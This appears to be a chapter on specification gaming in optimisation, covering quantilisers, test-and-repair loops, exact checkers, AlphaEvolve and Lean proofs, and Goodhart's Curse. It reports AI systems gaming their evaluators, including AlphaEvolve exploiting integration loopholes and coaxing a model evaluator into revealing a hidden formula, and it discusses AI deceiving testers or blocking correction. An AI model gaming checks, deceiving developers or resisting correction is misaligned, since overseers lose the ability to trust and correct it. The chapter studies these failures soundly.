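### Ensembles and varied simulators

Ensembles are popular because they are simple. Several networks that fit the same data may give different predictions for designs far from that data, so the lowest prediction tends to be a conservative estimate where data is scarce. But in the benchmark, using the average prediction worked slightly better than using the lowest. Much of the benefit of ensembles may therefore come from averaging out the errors of individual networks.

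An ensemble fails when its members all have the same error. For example, ten straight lines fitted to different samples of the measured designs between 0 and 0.5 would all predict a value near 11.7 at x = 3.

Varying a simulator's parameters, as Jakobi did with his robots, creates a similar group of models. Averaging a design's scores over the settings reduces the benefit of an exploit that works in only one of them, but a large enough exploit still produces the highest average. A design that scores 1,000 in one of ten settings and nothing in the others averages 100, which beats a sound design that scores 30 in all ten.

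Ranking designs by their worst score would reject the exploit. This takes ten simulations per design, and it may reject a good design because of a setting that never occurs in practice. Neither rule corrects for physics missing from the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model buckling, it will miss buckling whatever value it uses for the metal's stiffness.

### Quantilisers

All these methods return the design with the highest adjusted score, so if a fault still gives a bad design the top score after the adjustment, they return that design every time. A *quantiliser* instead picks at random from a group of high-scoring designs. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a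 crash.

The method needs a *trusted distribution* D, a way of sampling designs that rarely does harm, such as picking at random from designs by experienced engineers. The program samples many designs from D, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and returns one of those at random. A design x in the top fraction has probability D(x)/q of being returned, and every other design has probability zero, so no design becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

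This also limits the expected harm. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm from design x that the score leaves out, let k be its average under D, and let Q(x) be the probability that the quantiliser returns x. Then

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ D(x)c(x)/q = k/q.

With q = 0.01, the average hidden harm is at most 100 times the average for the trusted distribution.

In the earlier example with a million designs, one design was worth −50 but scored 1,000, and a full search always returned it. Suppose the trusted distribution gives every design an equal chance. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,000, so it returns the faulty design once in 10,000 runs on average.

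| Fraction kept, q | Chance of returning the faulty design | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 95.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 98.5 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | −50 |

At q = 0.01, this protection lowers the average true value by only half a point, from the best design's 100 to 99.5. A best-of-100 search also limits the increase in any design's probability to a factor of 100, but its average true value is slightly lower, at 99.0.

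A quantiliser gives up more performance when the best designs are rare. If true values are normally distributed and the scores are exact, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.86. If only one design in 10^30 is any good, as may be true of random layouts on a grid, almost all of the top 1% will be useless. Making q small enough to find the good ones could increase the expected harm by a factor of up to 10^30. A quantiliser therefore needs a trusted distribution that already produces good designs fairly often.

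### When a quantiliser's guarantee fails

The k/q limit assumes that everything the score leaves out is harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Let I(x) = V(x) − U(x) be the hidden part of a design's value, which is the error with its sign reversed. If I averages at least −k under D and never exceeds c, then

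average true value ≥ average score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

When c is zero, this is the same limit as before. The quantiliser has the best guarantee of any method that makes some design 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution D, and makes no design's probability grow by a larger factor. Drawing designs from D itself guarantees the average score under D minus only k, which is better when k is large. The quantiliser's guarantee becomes worthless if c can be arbitrarily large.

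Suppose engineers draw equal numbers of two kinds of bracket, A and B. The score gives A 1 point and B 2 points, but A has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and B has a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden value averages zero across the engineers' designs, so this trusted distribution looks harmless. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 returns only B, which has a true value of 2 − 1,000 = −998. If hidden value has no upper or lower limit, copying the engineers is the only strategy with any guarantee.

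Carey's analysis also shows a weakness in distance penalties. If designs vary continuously, any single design has probability zero under D. A program that always returns the design with the best combination of score and similarity makes that design infinitely more likely than it was under D, so the k/q argument puts no limit on the harm this can do, even if the design closely resembles its neighbours.

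Carey tested quantilisers on three video-game and control tasks, with recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. The programs received only a flawed score. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A program trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

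The quantilisers beat the score-maximising programs on all three tasks. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than simply imitating people on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball and on driving a car out of a valley. Carey had expected pinball to go best, because it was the only task where the guarantee applied.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball and 3,835 of the hopping task, so the top 1% contained about four pinball recordings and 38 hopping recordings. The quantilisers also had to learn to imitate the selected recordings, and the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in that imitation. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote that how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem.

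Someone must still choose D and q, even for a perfect quantiliser. *Embedded Agency* warns that it is tempting to keep lowering q, because doing so seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The table shows this pattern. Results improve at each step as q falls from 1 to 0.001, so someone lowering it might well continue. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantiliser designing its own successor has no particular reason to make the successor a quantiliser.

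A rare fault also becomes likely if the program runs often enough. With q = 0.01, a company that runs the million-design search 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the faulty design at least once. This risk may be acceptable for brackets, which the company can test before selling.

### Optimise, test and repair

If the engineer can test new designs, she can correct the specification as she goes. The program searches for the highest score, and she tests the design it returns in a more accurate simulator or in reality. If the design disappoints her, she corrects the simulator, surrogate or objective and searches again.

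This avoids the need to check the whole space. Suppose the last design, x*, passes a test which shows that its score is too high by at most t. Let x′ be any good design that the corrected score underestimates by at most b. Then

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − t ≥ U(x′) − t ≥ V(x′) − b − t.

The result by Buckman and colleagues follows the same steps, but its limit on overestimates must hold for every design in the space. Here the limit only has to hold for the design the engineer tests. The score may overrate any number of other designs, as long as none of them scores highest. In the million-design example, two tests are enough. The first test exposes the faulty design, the second search returns the design worth 100, and the second test confirms it.

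The loop can also correct a surrogate that is wrong almost everywhere. Suppose the engineer in the straight-line example, where V(x) = 4x − x⁴, has measured only x = 0 and x = 0.5. In each round she fits the simplest polynomial through all her measurements, searches between 0 and 3, and measures the design the search returns.

| Round | Fitted curve | Returned design, x | Predicted value | Measured value |
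|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line | 3 | 11.6 | −69 |
| 2 | Quadratic | 0.43 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Cubic | 0.85 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | Quartic | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Four measurements lead to the best design, even though the first model was very wrong for most of the space. This is partly because the true value is a polynomial and the measurements contain no noise.

The engineer still has to build a first design worth −69. She can avoid this by keeping the loop but never letting the search go more than 0.5 beyond the furthest design she has measured. The first three designs are then x = 1, 1.36 and 0.99, worth 3.0, 2.0 and 3.0, so she finds an almost perfect design without testing a bad one.

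The loop needs fewer rounds when each correction fixes the scores of more designs. If the engineer tests the bracket with 6 mm rods and lowers only that bracket's score, the next search may return one with 6.01 mm rods. If she instead adds a formula for buckling, that one correction fixes the score of every solid-rod bracket whose rods are too thin. A failed test therefore helps most when she works out why the design failed.

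### Choosing what to test

When tests are expensive, a design with an uncertain prediction may be a better one to test than the design with the highest predicted value. Suppose a surrogate predicts 10 for one design, give or take 1, and 9 for another, give or take 5. The second design's true value might be as high as 14, and the engineer would learn more from testing it. If she has no tests left and must choose a design to use, the first is safer.

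Kim and colleagues describe how the program treats uncertainty as the main difference between searching with and without new measurements. The program should look for designs that are both promising and uncertain while it has a budget for tests, then avoid uncertain ones when the budget runs out. They suggest exploring first to gather data, then searching cautiously for the final design.

Both stages need good estimates of uncertainty. Gaussian processes are a standard way to produce them, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. Neural networks handle more data, but their uncertainty estimates are often less reliable.

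The circuit-board study by Liang and colleagues shows how much a few simulator runs can achieve. The program uses the surrogate to choose a direction for changing the metal rectangles on a board, then tests a trial step in that direction with a full simulation. If the step helps enough, the program tries other step sizes. Otherwise, it tries random changes. It always includes the unchanged board among the candidates, so it never accepts a change that scores worse in the simulator.

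| Method | Simulator runs per board, ordinary targets | Reduction in mismatch | Simulator runs per board, unusual targets | Reduction in mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 1 | 1.5% | 1 | 3.1% |
| Random changes, chosen by simulator | 7 | 12.5% | 17 | 11.0% |
| Surrogate's direction, random changes if it fails | 7 | 19.1% | 17 | 18.0% |
| Surrogate's direction, reversed if it fails | 7 | 18.1% | 17 | 19.8% |
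| Surrogate's direction and random changes together | 11 | 21.2% | 29 | 19.5% |

The number of runs includes the final evaluation of each board. With the same number of runs, choosing directions with the surrogate works much better than choosing them at random. Extra runs helped on ordinary targets, but on unusual targets the method with 29 runs did no better than the best method with 17. Each simulation may take up to 15 minutes, so 29 runs could take about seven hours if the computer runs them one at a time.

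Liang and colleagues use the simulator to repair each design, but they don't retrain the surrogate. The program therefore uses the same faulty surrogate for the next board and has to run simulations again to repair the design. An engineer who added the simulation results to the surrogate's training data might need fewer simulations over time. The researchers also warn that simulation alone is not enough to approve a board for manufacture or safety-critical use, because the simulator has errors too.

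### When the loop fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth observes that most technical fields progress by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If people can make AI systems safe this way, he argues, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on situations where the method fails. This argument concerns where to direct research and doesn't show that such situations are likely.

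The loop fails if the first serious failure can't be undone. For example, Wentworth mentions the possibility of a sudden jump in AI capability, after which the first system of the new kind has to be right. The loop also fails if tests can't reveal the fault, as when an AI system behaves well during testing to deceive its developers.

Faults can become hidden for more ordinary reasons. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before, and the unreported faults are not repaired because nobody sees them. He thinks training AI systems on human ratings has a similar effect, because it favours behaviour whose flaws the raters overlook.

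Any test can lose its value like this if the engineer keeps searching until a design passes. Suppose a test misses one faulty design in a hundred. If the search proposes a hundred different faulty designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The repaired specification may therefore end up with faults that the test cannot detect. The engineer can reduce this risk by fixing the cause of each failure and by keeping a separate final test that she never uses to guide the search.

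Sometimes people don't know what to test for. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord watches an enemy prepare gunpowder from manure, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser could warn him that the powder will explode, while another could claim that the preparation is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar and find gaps in his defences. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives at home from instructions he doesn't understand. Hiring better experts may not help, since he would need expertise to recognise them.

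Other tests are too slow. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. If each round of design and testing takes 30 years, only three rounds fit in a century. Engineers can sometimes speed up a slow test, for instance by loading a bracket a million times in a week, but they must already suspect what kind of damage to look for.

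Another objection is that each repair leads the search to the next fault. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects society to keep building measures of what people want and fixing them as they fail. For instance, a police force judged by the number of complaints might start to suppress complaints, and people would notice and improve the measure. Christiano expects this to work until the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error, which would again optimise something easy to measure.

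Whether repairs eventually remove all the faults depends on the problem. An engineer may need only a few repairs if the search space stays the same and each repair removes a whole cause of failure. A bracket can break in only a limited number of ways, and other engineers have already catalogued most of them. GenProg, the program-repair system, stopped returning bad patches after two rounds of improvements to its tests, but it found no good ones.

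The faults are much less likely to run out if the search grows stronger between repairs or can affect more of the world. Drela's aerofoil program needed more operating points each time he gave it more freedom over the shape. An engineer can check whether the faults are running out by recording how often the returned designs fail. If 300 in a row pass a reliable test, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as later searches have the same strength and solve the same kinds of problem. She has to restart the count if she doubles the search space.

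## When specification is not the bottleneck

In a few fields, people can write down exactly what they want, and a computer can check whether a design has it. An *exact checker* is an evaluator that, by definition or by proof, measures the property people want. Its error e(x) is zero for every design, so the returned design is worth exactly its score. If a search keeps the best design it has found, running it longer can't make the result worse.

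A small rate of false acceptances is enough to spoil this. Suppose a program tries to prove a hard theorem, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being valid. With an exact checker, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one valid proof, and 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance. Now suppose the checker also accepts one in a hundred of the invalid attempts. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is

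0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%,

and more attempts don't raise it. If only one attempt in a million is valid, the share falls to about 0.01%. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers. False rejections do much less harm, since a checker that rejects half of the valid proofs only doubles the number of attempts.

### What makes a score exact

In a board game, the rules define what counts as a win. There are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill a tic-tac-toe board, so a program can play out all of them and work back from the results to the best first move. Chess has far too many possible games for this. A chess program looks some moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, and like any surrogate, this estimate can be wrong. Looking further ahead tends to help, partly because more of the lines it examines reach the end of the game, where the rules decide the result. The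 software also has to apply the rules correctly. The evolved tic-tac-toe programs that won by crashing their opponents exploited the software around the game, not a fault in the rules.

Two circuits are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input. To check this, engineers connect both circuits to the same inputs and use a solver either to find an input for which the outputs differ or to prove that none exists. For example, a circuit that computes "a and b, or a and not b" is equivalent to a wire that carries a, which can be confirmed by checking the four combinations of a and b. Larger circuits have too many inputs to try, so the solver has to analyze their structure.

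AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly improve a program, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the modified circuit had to pass a check that it still worked correctly. An equivalence check compares a new circuit only with the old one, so it would preserve any mistake in the original. It also doesn't cover speed or power use.

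Many mathematical problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, looked for the largest set of points on a 64 by 64 grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle. To check a set of 112 points, a computer compares distances in 227,920 triples, which takes moments. The squared distances are whole numbers, so there is no rounding. But there are about 10^221 ways to choose 112 points. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team advised it to look for near-symmetrical sets with most points close to the edge.

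### AlphaEvolve

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes a new program based on them. The computer runs it, the evaluator scores it, and the higher-scoring programs are used in the next round.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, mostly used it to evolve search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow request to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. When they wanted a general method, they asked for a program that worked for every problem size, and they scored it on many sizes.

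Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in roughly 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on them in 20%. A later study, which covered 67 problems and included the failures, also found that the system matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
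| Points on a 100 by 100 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 160 | 164 |
| Multiplications needed for two 4 by 4 complex matrices (fewer is better) | 49 | 48 |
| Upper bound on a constant for a function's overlap with its mirror image (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |

The matrix result improved on a method from 1969. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes it as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. A computer can check the result by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with those of ordinary matrix multiplication. The University of Lille now lists a variant that doesn't need complex numbers. A program that splits 1,024 by 1,024 matrices into blocks and applies the method at all five levels needs (48/49)⁵ times as many multiplications as the 1969 method, or about 10% fewer. This count is exact, but it leaves out additions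 and the time spent moving data, so the algorithm with the lowest count may still be slower on a real computer.

### Weak verifiers in exact subjects

Even when a mathematical problem is exact, the program that scores solutions to it may not be. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

In their first attempt at any problem, the researchers let the system propose any mathematical function and estimated the integrals numerically. The system always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly well. For instance, a method that samples a function's height at fixed points misses a spike between them. The researchers said that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, whose integrals a computer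 can calculate without sampling.

Another problem asked for the smallest possible share of triangles in a network at each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one correct point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas. AlphaEvolve soon scored better than the known optimum, because the true curve bulges above the straight lines in places and AlphaEvolve had placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

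A simpler curve shows both the fault and the repair. The area under y = 2x − x² between 0 and 1 is 0.67. A program that submits only the two end points is scored on the straight line between them, which has an area of 0.5, even though both points are correct. The curve never falls and its slope never exceeds 2, so the evaluator can draw a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 2 to the right, and count only the area below all the lines. The two end points now score 0.75. Adding the midpoint lowers this to 0.72, and further points bring it closer to 0.67 but never below, so any remaining error can only count against a design. Georgiev and colleagues made the same repair with a slope of 3, and the search then converged to the correct answer.

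They used a similar approach for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps. Their evaluator instead divided the object into cells and counted only the cells it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of 1.77, so the lower figure was enough to claim an improvement.

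Another fix is to use exact arithmetic. Most computers add 0.1 and 0.2 and get slightly more than 0.3, and a search can exploit such rounding errors when a condition is only barely met. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

The least reliable evaluator was a cheap language model. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden function by asking the model questions, and the model had instructions never to reveal the function completely. The programs came to word a question so that the model repeated the formula in its reply. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", but its answers were often wrong.

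In the integration and triangle problems, impossible scores revealed the fault. In an open problem, the best possible score may be unknown, so a faulty score could look like a discovery. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends giving every incorrect candidate a failing score, however fast or efficient it is, instead of weighing correctness against other goals.

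An evaluator can also score every case it tests correctly but test too few cases. One task was to tile an n by n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The team asked for a method that worked for every n but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. The resulting program was optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent for other sizes.

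Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours on average to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Even in mathematics, writing the specification can be a large part of the work.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

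A proof in ordinary language has no exact checker. When OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics, can automate part of this review. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a series of small steps. A program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted.

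In formal proof search, a language model can try any number of arguments because the proof checker rejects wrong ones. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents this as a way around the unreliability of language models and tests it on open problems at large scale.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, each on a problem that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a step. This rules out skipped steps of that kind, but a reader also has to check that the files don't add an axiom that assumes the result.

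A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would normally reject a formalised proof containing a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but thinks that some of the proofs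 contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't show that the statement is new or important, or that it means what the mathematician intended. For example, if someone wants to know whether positive whole numbers can satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ but forgets to write "positive", Lean will accept x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 as a solution, although no positive solution exists. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. Any property can be proved of all even primes greater than 2, because there are no such primes.

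Lean's conventions can cause similar mistakes. It defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean.

People can also state a problem correctly and still misjudge its answer. In one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the full set of valid inequalities and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The search indicated that the set was slightly larger. They had overlooked a consequence of their own condition that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the new inequalities.

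When a mismatch makes a statement easier to prove, mismatches will be more common among a prover's successes than among all the statements it tries. Suppose 2% of the formal statements in a collection are accidentally easy, and the prover succeeds on 90% of those but on only 10% of the others. The share of its successes that prove the wrong thing is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%,

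or eight times the rate in the whole collection. A stronger prover that succeeded on 95% of the easy statements and 50% of the others would bring the share down to about 4%. The 42% figure for OpenAI's release counts formalisations and gives no rate of mismatches. To measure that rate, specialists would have to compare the statements of successful proofs with the original problems. If they compared 100 chosen at random and found no mismatch, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%. Reading the statements usually takes much less work than reading the proofs, so a Lean proof still saves reviewers a great deal of effort.

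### Limited by search or by evaluation

When the checker is sound, failures often come from the search. OpenAI's 372 families are about 9% of the number of problems it posed. Some of the remaining problems may be impossible to solve as stated, but better specifications would probably not have helped with most of them.

AlphaEvolve's results on *Nikodym sets* show a limit in its search. These are sets of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set, and smaller sets are better. In a plane of q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, and it eventually did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of 94,000. The evaluator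 hadn't changed, so the limit must have been in the search.

An exact score can also give the search too little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would not have shown which arrangements were close to a solution, so they measured how far each pair was from touching. The search reached an almost perfect arrangement in two hours, while an earlier team had needed about four months of processor time for one solution and about one month for another. A search may also stop improving because it has reached the best possible design. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, and the researchers think seven is probably the maximum.

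Other problems have a correct score that takes too long to calculate. In the *ring loading problem*, which comes from the design of communication networks, scoring a construction with m pairs of numbers exactly requires checking 2^m combinations. AlphaEvolve improved a lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119 using 15 pairs, which meant checking 32,768 combinations for each score. With 30 pairs, each score would require checking about a billion combinations.

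Accurate engineering simulations also take a lot of computing time. At 30 core-hours per wing, simulating 100 wings takes 3,000 core-hours. If true values are normally distributed and the simulator is exact, the best of the 100 wings will be, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A surrogate that takes one core-second per wing can score a million wings in about 280 core-hours. If its errors are also normal and its scores correlate with the true values at r, the wing it ranks highest will be, on average, about 4.86r standard deviations above the mean. The surrogate therefore finds a better wing when r is above about 0.52, using less than a tenth of the computing time.

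The calculation assumes that no wing has an unusually large error. When an engineer replaces a slow simulator with a fast surrogate, the bottleneck may shift from evaluation to the specification.

### A practical test

An engineer can run an experiment to find out which limit she faces. She keeps the search space, simulator and objective fixed, and varies how many designs the search tries, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. She then measures the true value of each returned design with a method the search never used, such as a test rig.

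| As the search grows stronger, the score | The true value | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Search |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Specification |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Unclear |

AlphaEvolve improved its result in this way on a second overlap problem. A quick run raised the best known lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962, and a longer run raised it to 0.961. Each function it found proves its own bound, so the true result improved along with the score. On the triangle problem, by contrast, the original evaluator's score kept improving past the point where true improvement was possible.

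If both stay flat, she can try a different optimiser with the same budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between three open systems that resemble AlphaEvolve, and its own system beat the other two on six of nine problems. If another optimiser finds a better design under the same specification, the first search was stuck. If several optimisers stop at the same score, a better search space may help more than another optimiser.

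One run at each setting is rarely enough to compare them reliably. Georgiev and colleagues measured how quickly AlphaEvolve improved a bound, averaging over 100 runs with two processor threads and, separately, over ten runs with twenty. The runs with more threads reached good results much sooner, at a higher total cost, but the measurements were still noisy even after averaging.

For random searches, the engineer can save work by reusing one large sample. She scores N designs and ranks them from the lowest score to the highest. If V_i is the true value of the design with rank i, the average result of choosing the best of n is

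Σ V_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that design i has the highest score in a random group of n. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the top 44 designs have more than 99% of the weight, so she can get a good estimate by measuring only those.

The independent measurement has to capture what the designer cares about. In Flynn's genetic-circuit experiment, more search improved the designs by one measure and worsened them by another. A second simulator with the same weaknesses as the first could also lead the designer to conclude wrongly that the search is the bottleneck.

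The test's result holds only up to the strongest search the engineer has tried. In the earlier example with one faulty design in a million, the test identifies the search as the bottleneck up to about 800 designs and the specification beyond that. Even if she ran the test ten times with 10,000 designs each time, she would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the faulty design.

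## When the objective is meant to express human values

An engineer can test a wing in a wind tunnel to find out whether its score was right, but nobody has such an instrument for human values. If an AI system pursues an objective meant to express those values, people may have to carry out its plans before they can tell how good the plans are. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that a powerful system of this kind will tend to find the flaws in its objective. Yudkowsky coined the name for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse.

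### The argument in steps

1. People try to pass their values V to a powerful AI, which ends up with a score U that is close to V but not identical.
2. The AI searches a very large space of plans for one with a very high U.
3. Plans with a very high U are disproportionately plans that U overrates, especially where the AI learned people's values badly and the errors are large.
4. Some of the plans that U overrates most are terrible by V.

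The AI is therefore likely to choose a terrible plan. It can do this without any ill will towards people, because it is only looking for high values of U. A more powerful AI searches more plans, so it can find smaller loopholes.

The first three steps lead only to disappointment. In titotal's first charity model, the top-ranked charity was overrated, but funding it was still the right policy. Harm requires the fourth step, which Arbital illustrates but does not prove. For instance, if an AI learned to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness, it might score highest by filling space with microscopic smiley faces.

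The fourth step depends on how large the largest errors are. If every error were small, the 2ε guarantee would ensure that the AI's plan was nearly as good as the best one, however powerful the search. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore follows only if the objective is badly wrong about some plan the AI could choose. This is more plausible for a general-purpose AI than for a bracket program, because a general-purpose AI's plans could affect almost anything people care about.

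### True values, target and estimate

An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat U as an estimate of human values and improve it with experience. Yudkowsky replies by separating three things. V is what people truly value, T is the formal target that the developers told the AI to learn, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. The error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning shrinks the first part, because a better-informed AI estimates T more accurately, but it doesn't change the second part. Suppose the developers define T as whatever human brains want most, according to some formula. By studying brains, the AI can learn what the formula implies, but not whether the developers chose the right formula.

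Another proposal is to keep the AI uncertain about values, so that it avoids plans that might be bad. Yudkowsky accepts that this could work for a while. A young AI that knows little about brains treats human behaviour as evidence about T, so it pays attention when someone warns it not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that T is highest when everyone is on heroin. People shouting "stop" no longer change its estimate of T, because it already knows everything that T depends on.

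Learning can make the choice worse. Suppose, for example, that the AI ranks plans by its estimate of T minus one standard deviation of its uncertainty.

| Stage | Plan | Estimate of T | Cautious score | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Ordinary help | 10 ± 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Early | Heroin for everyone | 30 ± 40 | −10 | −100 |
| Late | Ordinary help | 10 ± 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | Heroin for everyone | 100 ± 0 | 100 | −100 |

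The early AI chooses ordinary help and the late one chooses heroin. T was wrong from the start, but the early AI happened to be uncertain about the case where T was wrong, so the error didn't determine its choice.

Caution can also fail earlier, if the AI underestimates its uncertainty about some plan. If developers chose a target T that even a very capable AI could never be sure about, the AI couldn't learn what T is from shouts of "stop", because no evidence could settle the question. If they instead made the AI so cautious that it never underestimated a danger, Yudkowsky expects that it would do nothing at all, or be such a nuisance that its programmers would switch off the caution in cases that seem safe. The AI would then be searching for flaws in their definition of "safe".

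This reply applies to any scheme that has to be written down, since the written version may contain a mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake will be large. The heroin story also assumes that the developers can't replace T once they see where it leads, either because they notice too late or because the AI prevents them.

### When the curse applies

Yudkowsky admits that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". He gives a counterexample, due to Scott Garrabrant, in which score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, so picking the highest score remains the best strategy. He also notes that, in the smile example, maximising smiles would produce no happiness, but maximising true happiness would still produce more smiles than there are now, although perhaps only one in 10^30 of the possible number.

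The theorems of Kwa and colleagues about light and heavy tails are a partial answer, but they assume that errors are independent of true value. One reader of the Arbital article suggests instead that the curse may arise mainly when value depends on complex features that a neural network has to recognise, such as happiness in a scene. An optimiser can adjust the scene's huge number of details until the network detects happiness that isn't there. Garrabrant's model has only two normal variables, so it can't represent this process.

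Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a search drives every attribute left out of the objective to its minimum. Their condition for unlimited damage excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Neth considers this implausibly strict, since a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's.

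His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing an objective that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25, and Actual Balance holds. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to about 4.25, and Actual Balance fails.

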